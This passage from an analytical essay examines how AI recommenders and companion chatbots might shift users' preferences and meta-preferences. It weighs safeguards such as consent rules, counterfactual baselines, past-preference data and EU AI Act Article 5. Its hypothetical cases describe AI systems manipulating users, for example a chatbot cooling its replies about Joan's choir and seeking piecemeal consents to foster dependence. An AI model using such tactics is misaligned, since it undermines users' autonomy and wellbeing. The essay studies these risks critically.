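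| Second | 4 | Reading |
| Third | 7 | Football |
| Fourth | 5.5 | Reading |
| Fifth | 6.25 | Football |

With more orders, the weight of football gets closer to 6, the weight of reading, and the winner keeps alternating. At the higher orders this hardly matters, because the two interests are almost tied. But the difference between 4 and 7 is large, so a designer's choice between the second and third orders determines how Owen will spend his evenings.

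A fixed cutoff on how many orders of preference count is easy to implement and explain, but it leaves the highest of those orders unprotected. Adding more orders only delays a system that can start at the top and work its way down. If higher orders always override lower ones, the top order is also the best one to target, because a single change there can overrule everything below it.

Armstrong recommends keeping such extrapolation conservative and close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about. That suggests stopping where a person's convictions become weak, which might be at a different order for each person. However, a system could then gain by weakening an inconvenient conviction.

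### Going by last year's preferences

Armstrong also suggests that the AI work out what a person wanted from data it can't influence, such as their behaviour over the previous year. If Bob's system starts on 1 January, nothing it does in March can change what he refused to watch the previous autumn. So it can't improve its score by talking him out of his objection, which is already in the record.

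This removes the incentive to change the preferences that determine the system's score, but the system may still change Bob for other reasons. Derek's assistant served his original ambition and turned him into someone who hated the result. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

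The record also goes out of date. If it always covers the year before the system started, after ten years the system will be serving preferences that are at least ten years old. If it covers the most recent 12 months instead, a quarter of it will date from after the system started once three months have passed, and all of it will after a year. A system that plans more than a year ahead would then have a reason to change Bob now. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically retraining a model of what someone wants, since a person the system has already influenced may just ask to stay that way.

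Bob's behaviour last year may also provide little evidence of his meta-preferences. Armstrong considers using the meta-preferences Bob would have explicitly endorsed that year if asked, but admits that the AI could then influence the answers through its choice of questions. Last year's Bob might have said yes if asked whether he wanted protection from manipulation, and no if asked whether he wanted a company to decide what he could watch. The system can't change either answer now, but it can choose which question to put to its model of him.

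Outsiders could write the questions before the system starts, although they would have to foresee the kinds of influence it might use. Last year's answers may also reflect years of influence from other systems, such as somebody else's feed, even if this system couldn't have affected them.

### Asking what the person would have wanted without the system

People change even when no AI interferes, so designers could use the preferences a person would have had by now without the system. Everitt and colleagues propose doing this with ordinary preferences in recommenders. Carroll and colleagues define a range of "safe" shifts and suggest that it could consist of the shifts users would undergo without the system's influence.

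In a DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues express a related objective by scoring each step with the reward functions the person might have had at that time under inaction, weighted by their probabilities. We can adapt this to meta-preferences with the term g, the value that a person in state θ places on changing from θ′ to θ″ by means m. The system may cause the change at time t only if

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π₀) g_θ(θ′, θ″, m) ≥ 0.

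Suppose that, if the system had left Bob alone, there would be a 90 per cent chance that he still objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist and valued the change at −1,000. There would be a 10 per cent chance that his brother had convinced him and he valued it at 1,000. The average is −800, so the system isn't allowed to cause the change. If the chance that his brother had convinced him were 70 per cent, the average would be 400 and the system would be allowed to cause it. The rule can therefore take account of changes in Bob's preferences as he ages, and the system can't alter the probabilities because they describe what would happen if it did nothing.

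The baseline still permits any influence that the person would favour if they had developed without the system. Without his assistant, Derek would never become a poet and would keep his ambition, so he would still want the encouragement. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the approach gives up on improving people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. For example, if Amina's lessons teach her to value a difficult proof, her new standard never counts, because she wouldn't have it without the lessons. A stricter version requires people's cognitive states to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only inaction.

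It is also hard to say what "without" means. For a companion chatbot, the alternative might be an empty evening, a phone call to a friend or a rival company's chatbot, and each would lead to different preferences. If all of someone's friends use the system, a life without its influence would require different friends or a different society. A model trained on records of people using recommenders has little evidence about people who don't use them. An estimate of what Bob would want after a month without the system might be reasonable, but over ten years without it he might have had a different job and marriage.

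### A rule that covers itself

The staged route to influencing Bob starts with a preference that no rule protects. A single rule can leave the system no such place to start:

*The system may not change any of a person's preferences about change, including their preference for this rule, without their consent.*

The system needs Bob's consent to weaken his objection to conspiracy content, because that objection is a preference about change. It also needs his consent to make him more willing to consent, because his unwillingness is a preference about change too. The same rule applies at every higher order, so designers don't need a separate one for each. A constitution can similarly require a two-thirds vote for any amendment, including an amendment to the two-thirds requirement.

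This ends the series of levels, but a lot then depends on consent. Suppose Bob says yes to 2 per cent of requests by accident or because he is tired. If the system asks once a day and his answers are independent, the chance that he agrees at least once in a year is over 99.9 per cent. After one yes, the system could remove his objection for good. If the rule instead required him to agree to three monthly requests in a row, the chance that he would agree to all three by accident or from tiredness would be eight in a million. Designers would therefore have to limit how often the system asks, and preferably when, since it could also wait until he is in an agreeable mood.

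The rule can also keep people from hearing good reasons to change their minds. Suppose a sect has taught a woman never to let anyone question its teachings. The system needs her permission to offer an argument that would loosen this view, and she will never give it. Someone who was already a contented conspiracy theorist when he signed up would get the same protection as original Bob.

This lock-in is more serious the more of her life the system controls. If the rule applies to only one app, a friend or a novel may still change her mind. But if the same assistant chooses her news, answers her questions and summarises her letters, very little that could change her mind may reach her. The lock-in would be worse still if the rule also required the system to protect her preferences from other people.

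Humans also bind their later selves. Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The doctors then have to choose between two judgments by the same person, and the patient may not be grateful later that they overruled the refusal.

Psychiatric directives have some advantages over Bob's rule. The people who write them have usually been through earlier episodes, so they know what both states are like. The episode generally ends, and they can then rewrite the directive. Designers could provide a similar chance to revise by letting the rule lapse each year unless the person renews it, after a few weeks away from the system and with someone other than the system asking the question. This would reduce lock-in, but a system that planned more than a year ahead could try to influence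 the renewal.

### Limits set from outside the person

Lawmakers can set a limit that doesn't refer to the person's preferences. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

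Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the text, shows that neither of these bans mentions consent. But one of the new bans, which began to apply in December 2026, covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

If a ban on manipulation applied only when victims regretted the result, it would exempt the most successful manipulation, which leaves its victims pleased. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that authorities can act on their own initiative, or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. A technique can be illegal even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it. It can also be illegal if nobody intended it, for example when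 a chatbot learns to manipulate people during training on human feedback.

The guidelines still give consent some weight. A language-learning system may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and users freely agree. These users agree to a known method before it is used, unlike people whose approval was produced by the method itself.

The limit doesn't always follow people's preferences about change. In another of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission considers this legal because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. A smoker who wanted to quit but objected to hidden methods would have a complaint that Article 5 doesn't cover. The ban also allows ordinary advertising and open persuasion, and it might not cover Bob's system if becoming a conspiracy theorist did him no significant harm.

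To enforce the ban, authorities don't need to know anyone's meta-preferences, but they do need evidence about techniques, their effects and the likely harm. Much of this evidence is in private conversations. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

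According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first test of the Act's enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories, so the ban's effect on gradual changes in preferences is largely untested. An outside limit is at least harder for a single chatbot to remove, since it would have to persuade legislators as well as its user. Systems that talk to millions of voters might eventually persuade legislators too.

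### A user who comes to welcome dependence

Joan is 61 and has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. In January she installs a companion chatbot and tells her sister that she would hate to depend on it. The chatbot never lies to her. It is available at any hour, it brings up her worries before she does, and its replies are slightly cooler when she mentions her choir. By Christmas she talks to it for three hours a night and has left the choir. She says depending on it is one of the best things in her life.

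| Stopping point | Whose judgment counts | Result for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Joan's now, up to the fourth order | Permits the dependence once her highest-order preference favours it |
| Past data | Joan's in the year before she installed the chatbot | Forbids it if the record shows that she would have objected |
| Life without the system | That of a Joan who never installed it | Forbids it if she would still object |
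| Self-covering rule | Joan's, whenever the system needs her consent | Forbids weakening her objection unless she agreed to that |
| Article 5 | That of authorities and courts | Permits it unless there is a banned technique and significant harm is likely |

Using past data seems to protect Joan best at Christmas, but that data may contain nothing about chatbots. Somebody would have to infer her view from other evidence, such as how much she disliked relying on her former husband. And if arthritis keeps her at home five years later, relying on the same record could deny her company that she by then has good reason to want.

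The counterfactual test depends on what Joan would have done otherwise. If she had joined a second choir, she would probably still object to dependence. If loneliness had led her to a rival company's chatbot, she might welcome dependence, and the test could then permit her own chatbot to make her dependent. If every chatbot encouraged dependence, the test could excuse each one because the others would have had the same effect.

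Under the self-covering rule, a lot depends on what the chatbot asks. In March it asks whether it may message her first, and in June whether it may suggest a conversation before bed. She agrees to both. Neither request mentions her objection to dependence, although together they weaken it. To follow the rule, the chatbot would have had to predict this and ask her in January whether she was willing to lose the objection, and she would almost certainly have said no.

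Joan's case falls between two examples in the European Commission guidelines because she is dependent but cheerful. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which can lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. The other is a companion that people find more engaging because it seems human, which is legal as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. According to the guidelines, psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the separate ban on exploiting people's circumstances, but exploiting it may still violate the ban on manipulation. The cooler replies about the choir might be evidence of manipulation, if anyone found them among several hundred hours of conversation.

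The Commission proposed a more direct rule, the KIDS Act, in September 2026. It would require companion chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for harm that may emerge only over time. Those questions would arise for Joan too, but the proposal is meant to protect children and would help her only if her chatbot were also accessible to minors.

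### Which changes are legitimate

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. The argument starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes in them seem problematic and others don't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. Ammann concludes that alignment must prevent AI systems from causing illegitimate changes or obstructing legitimate ones. A system that prevented any change in the values of the woman from the sect would fail the second requirement even if it never manipulated her.

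For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. Ammann suggests starting by asking how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Unlike Christman's test, this approach doesn't have to rely on a person's own verdict about her history.

It also gives designers something to measure. In January, Joan could easily have deleted the chatbot, but at Christmas a week without it might make her miserable. A company could offer users a week off every three months and see whether fewer of them managed it over time. But good attachments are hard to give up too. Joan would be miserable if she lost her sister, and a new father can't pause parenthood to see whether he still approves of it. To tell these cases from harmful dependence, we need some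 view of which attachments are worth having.

The other stopping points also need value judgments. Somebody has to decide how many orders count, which year to use, what life without the system would be like, what counts as consent and how much harm is significant. Carroll and colleagues say that choosing an objective for a person whose possible reward functions disagree is a normative choice. A designer could not avoid that choice by collecting more data about Joan.

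But some of these judgments are much less controversial than others. Hardly anyone would defend using subliminal images to sell people ruinous loans, and a designer can prohibit this without a complete theory of legitimate change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. They point out that people generally manage to help their friends in acceptable ways even though their friends' preferences change, and that societies make group decisions despite proofs that no method of combining preferences is perfect.

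Wide agreement can be mistaken, as it was about slavery among Huck Finn's neighbours, and it can be hard to interpret. Most member states consulted by the European Commission saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but mainly because they had little experience of applying it. There is also no wide agreement about cases like Joan's. Her sister may think the chatbot kept her from real friendships for a year, while a neighbour may think it helped her through a lonely year. They could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have let it happen.
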